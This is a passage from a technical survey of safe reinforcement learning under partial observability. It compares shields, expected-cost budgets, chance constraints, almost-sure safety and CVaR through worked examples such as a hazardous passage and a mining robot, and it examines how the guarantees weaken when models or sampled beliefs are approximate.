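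In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) build a separate shield for each part of a model and allow only the actions that all of these shields allow. On a 10 × 10 version of Obstacle, this cut the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds. On a 16 × 16 version of Intercept, in which the agent must catch a robot before it escapes, the single-shield method ran out of time and the new one took 4,601 seconds. Agents with the combined shields committed no violations, but during learning they reached the goal in 75 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield.

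In the published state counts, the largest model for which the single-shield method finished had 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size that the new method handled had 49,235. This is a less than fivefold increase, although the paper describes the environments the new method can handle as two orders of magnitude larger.

The safety theorem also does not rule out cases where no action passes every shield. In the hall with two doors, a shield for {L} allows only the right door and a shield for {R} allows only the left. An agent that doesn't know which case it is in would have no allowed action.

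### Guaranteeing a minimum payoff

The same approach can guarantee a minimum total payoff. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* maximizes the expected discounted payoff among policies whose payoff is at least τ in every run. If a run falls short of τ, then after some finite step no later rewards could have made up the difference. Requiring a payoff of at least τ in every run is therefore equivalent to requiring it with probability one, and the same is true of avoiding bad states.

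In its main example, a robot earns 100 for mining a piece of ore, and γ = 0.5. The ore is of type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1. For each type, the robot has a fast method that fails permanently on the other type. It also has a safe method that works with probability 0.6 on either type and otherwise changes nothing. A sensor can identify the ore, but using it takes one step.

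Using the type 1 method immediately has the highest expected payoff, 45, but its payoff is zero in one run out of ten. Using the sensor first guarantees a payoff of 25. If τ = 5, the best policy is to try the safe method up to twice, then use the sensor. Its expected payoff is 37, and its worst payoff is 6.25.

To find such a policy, the planner calculates the highest payoff V(B) that the agent can guarantee from each support B:

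V(B) = maxₐ minₒ [ R(B,a) + γ V(B′) ]

An action's guaranteed payoff is the value of a game in which an opponent picks the observations. The planner also tracks the payoff the agent still needs, (τ − payoff so far) / γⁿ after n steps, and allows an action only if its guaranteed payoff is at least that much.

Before the robot has identified the ore, V(B) = 25. A failed attempt with the safe method takes one step and leaves the support unchanged, so an attempt guarantees 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. The required amount starts at 5 and doubles with each failure, so the safe method is allowed at 5 and 10. At 20, the robot must use the sensor, which guarantees 25. The robot's belief is the same before every attempt, so a policy based on the belief alone could not make this switch.

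Computing V exactly requires rewards that the agent can observe. Without them, the computation is at least as hard as the target discounted sum problem, which was open in 2017. The planner can still use a lower bound on V, which preserves the guarantee but may block useful actions.

On a version of RockSample with 10,207 states, the advance computation took 184 seconds. The average payoff stayed near 15.7 for guarantees of up to 6, then fell to 11.3 for guarantees above 6.5. In a hallway with traps, raising the guarantee from 0 to 5,150 lowered the average payoff from about 7,137 to 6,161.

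### Agents that must not run out of power

A battery can run out between charging stations even when expected energy use is within budget. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, therefore require that the agent never run out of energy and that it reach its goal with probability one. For each belief support and action, their shield stores the lowest battery level at which the agent may take the action. This avoids copying every state for each battery level.

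The shield is exact, meaning it blocks only actions that could exhaust the battery or leave the agent without a safe way to reach its goal. The agent must be able to observe its battery level and recognize a charging station. Ajdarów and colleagues tested POMCP with and without the shield, running each version 100 times. If the battery ran out in an unshielded run, the run ended without the agent reaching its goal.

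| Problem (states) | Never ran out: shield / no shield | Reached goal: shield / no shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 (64) | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% | 11 s |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 (400) | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% | 494 s |
| Electric car in Manhattan (22,434) | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% | 65 s |

Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the Manhattan result to a quick route that carried a small risk of running out of power. The unshielded car took this route, while the shielded car progressed more slowly. A designer who could accept an occasional stranded car might reasonably prefer the risky route.

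### When zero risk is too much to ask

Poupart and colleagues object that zero-probability limits are often infeasible or too cautious. This objection applies most clearly to sensors with unbounded noise. If the error follows a normal distribution, any reading can occur in any state, so no reading removes a state from the support. Even if an agent were 99.9999 percent sure that the trap was on the left, the shield would restrict its actions as if it had no idea where the trap was.

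A designer can ignore very large errors, but the agent is then no longer almost surely safe. Errors of more than five standard deviations occur about once in 1.7 million readings. Over a million independent readings, the probability of at least one such error is about 44 percent.

Learned perception raises the same difficulty, because a neural network may occasionally mistake almost any state for another. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested a support-based shield on models of systems with learned perception. In TaxiNet, where an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centerline, no support was winning. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the shield almost always left the agent stuck. The paper instead proposes a shield that accepts some risk.

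Accepting some risk does not always make the problem solvable. Suppose no support is winning, not even one with a single state. Then, whatever the true state and the policy, the agent has at least some fixed positive probability of failing within a certain number of steps. An infinite run therefore fails with probability one, so no chance constraint with Δ below 1 is feasible. A looser bound can still help in runs of limited length, and Scarbro and Mangal guarantee safety only over a finite horizon.

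The objection is much weaker when the agent has a fallback action that is safe even if it doesn't know exactly where it is. In Evade, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. Carr, Junges and colleagues show a case where the shield blocks moves to the south and east, and the agent scans, which shrinks its belief support. The mining robot can use its sensor, and in the passage problem the agent can always take the detour. A fallback may bring little reward, but it makes zero risk achievable even when the sensors are unreliable.

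Computing the winning region shows in advance whether such fallbacks are enough. If the starting support is in the region, the shield blocks any action that could leave the agent without a safe continuation. If the solver has found the largest region and the starting support is not in it, no policy can meet the requirement, so the designer must change the system or accept some risk.

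## One problem solved under all three constraints

The passage problem is small enough to solve by hand under each constraint. The passage is hazardous with probability 0.1, and an inspection is correct with probability 0.9. Crossing gives a reward of 10 if the passage is clear and 0 if it is hazardous, the detour gives 4, and inspecting reduces the reward by 1. The budget ĉ and the risk bound Δ are both 0.05.

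### Six deterministic policies

The agent can act at once, in two ways, or it can inspect and then choose one of two actions after each of two readings. That makes six deterministic policies:

| Policy | Expected reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 9 | 0.1 |
| Inspect, then cross whatever the reading | 8 | 0.1 |
| Inspect, then cross only after a "clear" reading | 7.82 | 0.01 |
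| Take the detour at once | 4 | 0 |
| Inspect, then cross only after a "hazardous" reading | 3.18 | 0.09 |
| Inspect, then take the detour whatever the reading | 3 | 0 |

Under the third policy, the agent crosses safely with probability 0.81, takes the detour with probability 0.18 and fails with probability 0.01. The expected reward is therefore

0.81 × 10 + 0.18 × 4 + 0.01 × 0 − 1 = 7.82

Compared with crossing at once, the agent gives up 1.18 of reward and fails a tenth as often.

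### The best policy under a bound of 0.05

In this problem, the expected-cost and chance constraints allow the same policies. The best deterministic policy inspects first and crosses only if the reading is "clear". It has a value of 7.82 and uses only a fifth of the permitted risk.

A randomized policy can use the rest. Suppose the agent crosses at once with probability p and otherwise follows the inspecting policy. Its risk reaches the bound when

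0.1p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.04/0.09 = 4/9

and its expected reward is 4/9 × 9 + 5/9 × 7.82, or about 8.34.

The multiplier confirms that no other mixture does better. It is the extra reward from crossing at once divided by the extra risk, λ = 1.18/0.09, or about 13.1. Reward minus λ times risk is 7.69 for both policies in the mixture and lower for the other four. Adding λĉ = 0.66 gives the dual program's upper bound, which is again 8.34 after rounding.

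The designer could instead subtract a penalty for failure from the reward. Based on these figures, the agent would cross at once if the penalty were below 13.1. Between 13.1 and 382, it would inspect and cross only after a "clear" reading, and above 382 it would take the detour. A rough guess at the penalty would probably be good enough here, but no penalty makes the agent prefer the mixture.

In four runs out of nine, the randomized agent draws the plan to cross at once, and its risk is then 0.1, twice the bound. The recursive budget of Ho and colleagues rules this out by subtracting 0.1 from the remaining budget as soon as the agent crosses uninspected, so the best reward falls back to 7.82. Imposing the chance constraint at every belief still allows it, because the agent makes the random draw at the starting belief, where the overall risk is still 0.05.

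### Almost-sure safety and a nearly perfect instrument

Under almost-sure safety, the agent takes the detour and earns 4, because neither reading rules out a hazard.

Now suppose the instrument is right 99.99 percent of the time. Inspecting and crossing only after a "clear" reading would earn 8.3994 and fail once in 100,000 runs. Almost-sure safety still requires the detour, for less than half the reward. If the instrument is perfect, the same inspecting policy never fails, and the best reward jumps from 4 to

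0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4

Raising the instrument's accuracy from 99.99% to 100% more than doubles the reward the agent can earn under the almost-sure constraint, but hardly matters under the other two. Whether this jump is reasonable depends on whether the designer really can't accept one failure in 100,000 runs and whether anyone can justify calling the instrument perfect.

Randomizing does not help the almost-sure agent. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) prove in *Randomness for Free* that for any randomized policy in a POMDP, some deterministic policy achieves a given goal with at least the same probability. Their proof treats a randomized policy as an average over deterministic ones, and the same idea works when the agent also maximizes reward. If the average failure probability is zero, every policy in the mixture must have a failure probability of zero, except any drawn with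 probability zero. At least one of these safe policies earns at least the average reward. The argument fails with a bound of 0.05 because a feasible mixture can include a policy with a risk of 0.1.

### When expected cost equals the probability of failure

Let N be the number of failures in a run. If each failure costs 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is E[N]. If the run also ends at the first failure, N can only be 0 or 1, and

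E[N] = 0 × Pr(N = 0) + 1 × Pr(N = 1) = Pr(at least one failure)

Poupart and colleagues recommend this as a practical way to limit the probability of disaster within an ordinary constrained POMDP. Any solver for expected-cost budgets can then enforce a chance constraint, if it can work without discounting.

If runs continue after a failure, the expected cost counts repeated violations. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden area in one run out of a hundred and commits ten violations before leaving. The probability of any violation is 0.01, but the expected number is 0.1, so the robot meets a chance constraint of 0.05 but exceeds an expected-cost budget of 0.05. The expected number of violations is never less than the probability of any violation, so a policy that meets the expected-cost budget always meets the chance constraint with the same limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of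 Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint for fully observed models and call the undiscounted expected count a conservative approximation of the chance constraint.

To restore the exact equality without ending the run, a designer can add to the state a yes-or-no variable that records whether a failure has already happened, and assign a cost only to the first failure. The agent doesn't need to observe this variable, because costs in a POMDP can depend on the hidden state.

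Discounting causes an error in the dangerous direction. With γ = 0.95, a failure at step 50 has a discounted cost of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. A policy that is certain to fail at that step therefore passes a budget of 0.1, as does any policy whose first and only failure comes at step 45 or later. In the passage problem, waiting 14 steps before crossing would cut the discounted cost from 0.1 to 0.049 and bring it within the budget, although the passage would be no safer. (If rewards were discounted too, the wait would also halve the reward, so the agent would have little reason to do this.)

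The discounted figure is correct if γ stands for a real 5 percent chance that the run ends after each step, for reasons unrelated to safety, but not if the designer chose γ to make the computation easier.

Over a fixed number of steps, a discounted budget still gives some protection. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound for agents that learn to control robots. If the last step is T, every violation has a discounted cost of at least γᵀ, so

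Pr(any violation) ≤ (expected discounted cost) / γᵀ

With γ = 0.95 and T = 50, dividing by γᵀ multiplies the budget by 13. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.1, the designer would have to set the discounted budget at 0.0077. As the horizon grows, γᵀ shrinks toward zero, so no positive budget gives a guarantee over an unlimited horizon.

Mestres and colleagues allow an equal share of the target probability at each step and also discount these shares. For a target of 0.1 over the same 51 steps, this gives a budget of 0.036, which is proven only to keep the probability at or below 0.47. With γ = 0.99, the bound would be 0.13. They still discount because discounting combined with a smoothed version of the cost worked better in their experiments. They also show how to tighten the budget if the target has to hold exactly.

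If every failure has a positive cost and nothing else does, a budget of zero, a risk bound of zero and almost-sure safety are the same requirement, because the expected cost can be zero only if failures have probability zero. This holds with or without discounting. In the passage problem, the best reward falls smoothly to 4 as the bound approaches zero, provided the agent may randomize. With a bound of 0.001, it would follow the inspecting policy in one run out of ten, take the detour in the rest, and earn 4.38 on average. A deterministic agent has to take the detour whenever the bound is below 0.01.

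### What a budget implies about large costs

When costs can take many values, a budget still limits how often a run can be very expensive. If X is the total cost of a run, costs are never negative, and E[X] ≤ ĉ, Markov's inequality states that for any k > 0

Pr(X ≥ k) ≤ ĉ / k

This is because runs costing at least k contribute at least k × Pr(X ≥ k) to the average. In the cave of Ho and colleagues, the budget is 5 and a rover that always enters tunnel A incurs a cost of 10 half the time. The inequality limits the probability of a cost of 10 or more to 5/10, which this policy reaches, so no stronger general bound is possible. The two sides are equal whenever X can only be 0 or k and the policy uses its whole budget, which includes the case of a single failure with a cost of 1.

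The inequality is almost useless for costs only slightly above the budget. A policy that costs 5.01 in 998 out of 1,000 runs and nothing in the other two has an average cost just below 5, so it meets the budget on average even though nearly every run exceeds it. To keep the probability of a cost of 10 or more down to 0.05 using the inequality, the designer would need a budget of 0.5.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how often this kind of overspending happens on a simulated car-navigation task with a budget of 25. An agent trained with an expected-cost constraint had an average cost of 24.4, but it exceeded 25 in 36.4 percent of episodes, and those episodes cost 46 on average. A second agent, trained to limit the expected overspend, E[max(X − 25, 0)], exceeded the budget in 9.4 percent of episodes, which cost 31.4 on average. Its return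 was only slightly lower, at 33.3 compared with 34.0. An expected overspend of exactly zero would mean that no run exceeds the budget, but the training method tolerates a small excess.

A budget on expected cost allows this kind of variation but doesn't require it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left repeatedly, gaining 1 reward and suffering 1 damage each time, until it goes right. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If only expected damage is limited to 5, the paper gives a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second, damage exceeds 5 in a third of runs and reaches 10 in 16 percent. The first policy also meets the expected-damage limit, but that limit doesn't favor it over the second.

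A designer who mainly wants to avoid exceeding the cost budget can use a chance constraint to bound the probability of doing so. For fully observed models, Lu and Yi (2026) prove in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the number of samples needed to learn a policy with nearly the best reward grows at the same rate as without the constraint, apart from an added term for certifying the probability. The result assumes a solver for the planning problem. Planning is harder than learning here because the set of feasible policies is generally nonconvex.

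### Severity

A policy that always costs 1 has the same expected cost as one that costs 100 in one run out of a hundred and nothing otherwise, so a limit on expected cost can't distinguish them. That may be right for fuel or wear across a large fleet, but it poorly describes most people's attitude to injuries.

A chance constraint distinguishes the steady policy from the gamble, but it may favor the wrong one. If any positive cost counts as a violation and Δ = 0.05, the steady policy incurs a violation in every run and is infeasible, while the gamble has a risk of 0.01 and is feasible. The gamble would still be feasible if its rare cost were 10,000 instead of 100. If the designer counts only costs above 50 as violations, the steady policy also becomes feasible, but the size of the gamble's rare cost still has no effect. Almost-sure safety with the same threshold rejects the gamble, and would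 do so even if the probability of the rare cost were one in a billion.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs, is a middle course, because it depends on both the probability and the size of large costs. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) gives the general formula, which also works when many runs have the same cost:

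CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α }

With α = 0.05, the steady policy has a CVaR of 1. The worst 5 percent of the gamble's runs are the 1 percent that cost 100 and another 4 percent that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 20. A CVaR limit of 5 would therefore allow the steady policy and rule out the gamble.

Limiting CVaR to c guarantees that the expected cost is at most c and that a run's cost exceeds c with probability at most α. At α = 1, CVaR equals the expected cost, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the highest cost that can occur. *Saute RL* (2022) calls its almost-sure constraint "much stronger" than constraints on the average or on CVaR.

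If the only possible costs are 0 and 1, a CVaR constraint adds nothing to a chance constraint. A policy that fails with probability p below α has a CVaR of p/α, so in the passage problem a CVaR limit of 0.5 with α = 0.1 is the same as the chance constraint with Δ = 0.05. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, regard the two approaches as complementary, because chance constraints suit states that the agent must avoid and CVaR suits totals such as a trader's losses.

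With hidden states, the result also depends on which cost CVaR is applied to. Crossing at once and inspecting before crossing, whatever the reading, both fail in one run out of ten. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the actual cost is 1 for both. Pariente and Indelman apply CVaR to costs already averaged over the belief. The CVaR is then 0.1 for crossing at once, because the averaged cost is 0.1 in every run, and 0.5 for inspecting first, because a "hazardous" reading raises the averaged cost to 0.5.

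*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* instead applies CVaR to the hidden state at each step and then averages over observations. By that measure, crossing at once scores 1 and the inspecting agent scores 0.82 × 0.122 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.28, even though it ignores what it learned. Both works minimize their measures. To limit harm per run with CVaR, a designer would need to apply it to the actual total cost.

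### The three constraints compared

The table describes each constraint in its basic form, imposed from the starting belief, and assumes that the model is exact.

| Constraint | What it bounds | What it averages over | Does randomizing help? | What a single run may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most ĉ | The average discounted cost | Hidden states, observations and the agent's random choices, with each cost weighted by its size and timing | It can: 8.34 instead of 7.82 in the passage problem | Cost far more than ĉ, if such runs are rare enough |
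| Chance of violation at most Δ | The share of runs with at least one violation | The same sources of chance, with every violating run counted once | It can, by the same amount in the passage problem | Violate the constraint any number of times and with any severity, in up to a share Δ of runs |
| Almost-sure safety | Whether a violation is possible at all | Nothing, since only the set of possible states matters | No | Never violate the constraint, though it may incur any harm that the designer left out of F |

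## What survives when the model or the belief is approximate

The guarantees so far assume that the transition and observation probabilities are correct and that the agent computes its belief exactly. In practice, designers estimate the probabilities from data, and most planners for large problems store the belief as a finite set of samples.

### A model that is slightly wrong

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over the next state and observation is within ε of the true one in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities). If we run the same policy in the model and in the world, we can pair the two runs so that they separate with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that they have separated by step t is then at most tε.

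If each step costs between 0 and 1, the model's expected discounted cost is wrong by at most γε/(1−γ)², which is 90ε when γ = 0.9. An error of ε = 0.001 could then shift the expected cost by up to 0.09, which hardly matters for a budget of 5 but exceeds a budget of 0.05.

The probability of a violation within N steps is wrong by at most Nε, or 0.05 over 50 steps when ε = 0.001. Without discounting, this bound keeps growing with the length of the run. Almost-sure safety tolerates no error, because any positive ε allows a failure to which the model assigns probability zero.

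### Learning from a window of recent observations

In October 2026, Zaccaria and colleagues gave the first finite-time guarantees for an agent that starts without a model and has to learn by trial and error under an expected-cost budget. Their agent remembers only its last l actions and l + 1 observations. Each such window becomes a state of an ordinary constrained MDP with finitely many states.

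Forgetting the rest of the history is harmless only if old observations stop mattering. The condition that ensures this is filter stability ("filter" being another name for the belief update). Take any two histories, with beliefs b and b̂, and add the same action and observation to both. Filter stability requires a constant κ between 0 and 1 such that the new beliefs always satisfy

distance(b′, b̂′) ≤ (1 − κ) · distance(b, b̂)

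where the distance is again total variation. After l shared steps, the two beliefs can differ by at most (1−κ)ˡ. Zaccaria and colleagues prove that a policy's expected cost in the window model is then within

δ(l) = 2(1−κ)ˡ / (1−γ)²

of its true expected cost, provided each step costs between 0 and 1. The same bound holds for reward.

With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, the error bound δ(5) is 6.25. Total discounted cost can't exceed 10, so a five-step window guarantees very little. With l = 10, the error is at most about 0.2, which is small enough to be useful for many budgets. But the number of windows grows exponentially with l. In the gridworld that Zaccaria and colleagues use, which has four actions and five observations, there are about 16 million windows of length 5 and 5 × 10¹³ of length 10.

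Filter stability also rules out some of the problems for which POMDPs are most useful. Suppose the agent in the passage problem could inspect as often as it liked. Its probability of a hazard is 0.1 with no readings and 0.012 after one "clear" reading. If the next reading is "hazardous", these probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.1, so the gap between them widens from 0.088 to 0.4. Because the hazard never changes, an old reading is as informative as a new one, but an agent with a short window discards it. Zaccaria and colleagues cite a sufficient condition for filter stability, which requires the state to change randomly enough relative to how informative the observations are.

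### A tighter budget and an average over training

A policy that meets the budget in the window model may exceed it in reality by up to δ(l). The designer can allow for this by planning with the tighter threshold ĉ − δ(l), since every policy that meets it in the window model also meets the true budget. With κ = 0.5, the gridworld's budget of 0.692 would tighten to about 0.50 for a ten-step window. For a five-step window, the threshold would be negative, and no policy could meet it.

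Like CC-POMCP, the learning algorithm adjusts λ as it runs, but its guarantee covers finite training runs, not just the limit. The theorem bounds the average reward shortfall and constraint violation across the K policies produced during training. The bounds combine the window error, the error in estimating values from data, and an optimization error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

A guarantee that holds only on average over training is weak for a system that can do harm while it learns. A policy that exceeds the cost limit in one round can be offset by one that stays below it in another, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the final policy. The guarantee does apply to an agent that draws one of the K policies at random before each run, which is how Zaccaria and colleagues evaluate their method. For a fixed window, more data cannot reduce the error below a floor, and halving the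 part above the floor takes roughly sixteen times as many interactions. This rate also assumes that the agent keeps exploring enough, which Zaccaria and colleagues have not proved for their algorithm.

For comparison, their constrained benchmark, which used full knowledge of the gridworld's model, earned 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. The learner's own results, averaged over 10,000 rounds, were as follows:

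| Window length l | Reward | Cost | Over budget by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 1.374 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 1.233 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 1.023 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.991 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.929 | 0.237 |

Longer windows improved both figures, as the theory predicts. But even with the longest window, the learner was 34 percent over budget and still earned less reward than the constrained benchmark. These runs did not use the tightened threshold, because κ was unknown. In a separate test with l = 3, lower thresholds reduced both the cost and the reward. If κ were 0.5, δ(4) would be 12.5, more than the highest possible cost, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee for any window in the table.

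### A rare hazard that no sample contains

Planners that store a belief as samples can miss a hazard entirely. If a hazardous state has probability 0.001 and the planner draws 1,000 independent samples, the probability that none of them is hazardous is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In more than a third of cases, the planner therefore computes a risk of exactly zero. It would need about 4,600 samples to have a 99 percent chance of including the hazard at least once. If the hazard is permanent and the first set of samples misses it, later observations can't add it, because a standard update only reweights, copies or moves the states already in the set. Even a long series of "hazardous" readings would leave the estimated risk at zero.

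The effect of overlooking a failure with probability 0.001 depends on the constraint. Under a chance constraint with Δ = 0.05, it makes little difference. The same is true under an expected-cost constraint if the failure costs 1, but if it costs 10,000, the planner leaves out an expected cost of 10. Under an almost-sure constraint, overlooking a single state can make a forbidden action look permissible.

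Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, prove a general error bound. Their planner simulates each sampled state forward and multiplies its weight by the probability of the observation received. Take any function of the hidden state whose size is at most 1, such as whether the state is hazardous. With n samples, its weighted average is within a margin m of the true average with probability at least

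1 − 3 exp(−n t²), where t = m/d − 1/√n

as long as t is positive. The number d limits how much more probable the observations can make a state than it was under the distribution the planner sampled from. Before any observation, d = 1.

With 1,000 samples and d = 1, the bound applies only to margins above 0.032. It gives about 97 percent confidence that a hazard estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. Getting within 0.001 at 95 percent confidence would take about 9 million samples. In the passage problem, a "hazardous" reading has probability 0.9 if the passage is hazardous and 0.18 overall, so d = 0.9/0.18 = 5. The same guarantee then needs 25 times as many samples. The bound is loose for rare events because it has to hold for every function of the state.

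From this, Lim and colleagues derive a bound on the value of planning with sampled beliefs. The number of samples required does not depend directly on the number of states or observations, so the approach can work in continuous problems. The result concerns expected reward without a constraint.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* extends this kind of analysis to the average cost over the worst fraction α of a belief. Few samples fall in that tail, so the error bound contains a factor of 1/α and the required number of samples grows as 1/α². For α = 0.1, d = 1 and a single step, the theorem's condition at 95 percent confidence works out to about 6,000 samples. With that many, the error bound is still as wide as the whole range of possible costs. Narrowing it to a tenth of the range would take about 775,000 samples. The experiments used only 200 and still greatly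 reduced encounters with danger, but the penalties were not rare, occurring with probability 0.1 or 0.2.

Samples can still support a chance constraint if the planner accounts for sampling error. If all 1,000 independent samples are safe, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.003. That is enough for Δ = 0.01, but no finite number of safe samples is enough for Δ = 0. This confidence also applies to only one belief at a time, and a tree search may test thousands. The planner in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* checks every belief in its tree, but each belief is a set of samples, so the planner's safety guarantee depends on how accurate those samples are.

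### One missing transition

A shield depends only on which transitions and observations are possible, so errors in their probabilities do not change it. But if the model omits even one possible transition, the shield's guarantee can fail.

In the building with two doors, one of which has a trap behind it, the model might assume that the trap never moves when it actually switches sides with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent inspects, learns that the trap is on the left, and stores the support {L}. If it then spends 1,000 steps in the lobby and hall, the trap is on the right with probability 0.43, but the shield still allows only the right-hand door.

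A second inspection before leaving the lobby could reveal the error. If it showed the trap on the right, no state in the support {L} could explain the result, so the updated support would be empty. A designer can treat an empty support as an alarm that the model is wrong, but the alarm comes too late if the first contradictory observation is the failure itself.

Adding the missing transition to the model restores the guarantee, but the shield would then keep the agent in the lobby forever. In the revised model, the trap might move as the agent walks from the lobby to the hall, so the agent always arrives with the support {L, R} and neither door is safe. A designer who includes every conceivable transition may end up with a shield that permits nothing useful.

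A designer can't prove from data that a transition is impossible, either. It would take about 3 million trials of an action in a given state to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million transition at least once. If the designer can show that unmodeled events have a total probability of at most ε per step, a shielded agent fails within N steps with probability at most Nε. The almost-sure guarantee then weakens to a chance constraint, and its bound on the failure probability grows with the length of the run.

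### Shields built on conformal prediction

Some recent shields are designed to allow a stated error rate, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose the sizes of a predictor's past 99 errors are known, and the next error comes from the same source, so that any ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Then, with probability at least 95 percent, the next error is no larger than the 95th smallest of the past ones. This holds for any distribution of errors, even if the predictor is poor.

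*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a robot crossing a crowd. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps. The planner draws a region around each prediction, based on the last 30 prediction errors, and widens it after misses by a rule like the one ConstrainedZero uses for its threshold. It then treats those regions as unsafe and computes winning supports for the next three steps.

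The certificate is for 95 percent safety averaged over time, so it allows a robot to be too close to someone for 5 percent of every run. It also assumes that the robot's sampled belief is nearly perfect. The table shows the share of time the robot kept the required distance of 0.5 grid cells, averaged over 100 runs in the most crowded version of each scene.

| Scene (pedestrians) | No shield | Shield without error regions | Conformal shield | Closest approach with conformal shield |
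|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH (65) | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 0.42 |
| Hotel (55) | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 0.60 |
| GC (200) | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 0.25 |

The conformal shield met the 95 percent target in all three scenes. But in the GC scene, the closest approach averaged only half the required distance. Since distances can't be negative, the robot must have come too close at least once in about half the runs or more, and each of those runs is a failure under a chance constraint on the whole run. The shield also nearly doubled the travel time in that scene, from about 40 to 74 seconds.

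*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in the agent's perception of its own state. Its example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway's centerline. The perception network returns a set of states rather than a single estimate, and the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield allows an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. Unlike an ordinary POMDP shield, this one doesn't require the designer to model how camera images arise.

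This certifies the accuracy of each set for images like those used for calibration. A shielded aircraft visits different positions from the randomly steered one that supplies the initial calibration data, so even the claim that each allowed action is probably safe still needs a proof. Scarbro and colleagues leave that proof, and any guarantee for a whole run, to future research. For perfect perception, they prove a bound that assumes the agent always has an allowed action. If every allowed action has a risk of at most 0.1, measured over a short lookahead with the safest continuation, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 96 percent for 30 steps.

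In the simulations, raising the coverage from 95 to 99 or 99.5 percent made failures rarer but enlarged the sets, so the aircraft often had no action that was acceptable in every state in the set. It completed more runs with 95 percent coverage than with a shield that trusted the network's single best guess, but fewer with higher coverage. The benefit of a stricter setting therefore depends on whether the aircraft can safely stop and hand over to a person.

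### Reach-avoid control in belief space

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) divides the task of reaching a goal and avoiding an unsafe region among three controllers. The first steers the average of the sampled positions toward the goal. The second picks movements that reduce a learned measure of uncertainty about the robot's position. The third, a safety filter, changes each command as little as needed to keep enough of the sampled positions out of the unsafe region.

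Conformal prediction determines how many samples the filter must protect. With 8,000 samples and a target of 99 percent, it must protect 7,921 and can ignore the other 79. The guarantee covers the whole interval between two measurements. It assumes that the samples are independent draws from the true belief, that the filter can always find a suitable command, and that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. The first assumption holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

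Over M intervals, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.99ᴹ. Five measurements a second for ten seconds gives M = 50 and a guarantee of about 61 percent. To guarantee safety with probability 1 − δ over the whole run, the designer should set the risk per interval at 1 − (1−δ)^(1/M), which is about 0.001 for 95 percent safety over 50 intervals. The paper's printed formula has δ in place of 1 − δ, which would guarantee only a 5 percent probability of safety in this case.

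The robot did much better in simulation than the certificate guarantees. In a version of LightDark, it reached the goal without a violation in 99 of 100 runs, compared with 56 for the better of the two tree-search planners, CPFT-DPW. Without the safety filter, it succeeded in 3 runs, because the best measurements were available at the edge of the unsafe region. Without the information-gathering controller, it succeeded in 51. In a task where the robot has to locate itself by an antenna signal, the full system succeeded in 95 runs and the tree-search planners in none, though the planners' reward and cost were only proxies for the reach-avoid task.

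A third task shows how far the certificate can fall below actual performance. The robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and at first it could be almost anywhere. With a target of 99 percent per interval it would not move, so the designers lowered the target to 90 percent. Over 50 intervals, that target certifies a 0.5 percent probability of staying safe. With suitable settings, the robot stayed safe in 97 of 100 simulated runs.
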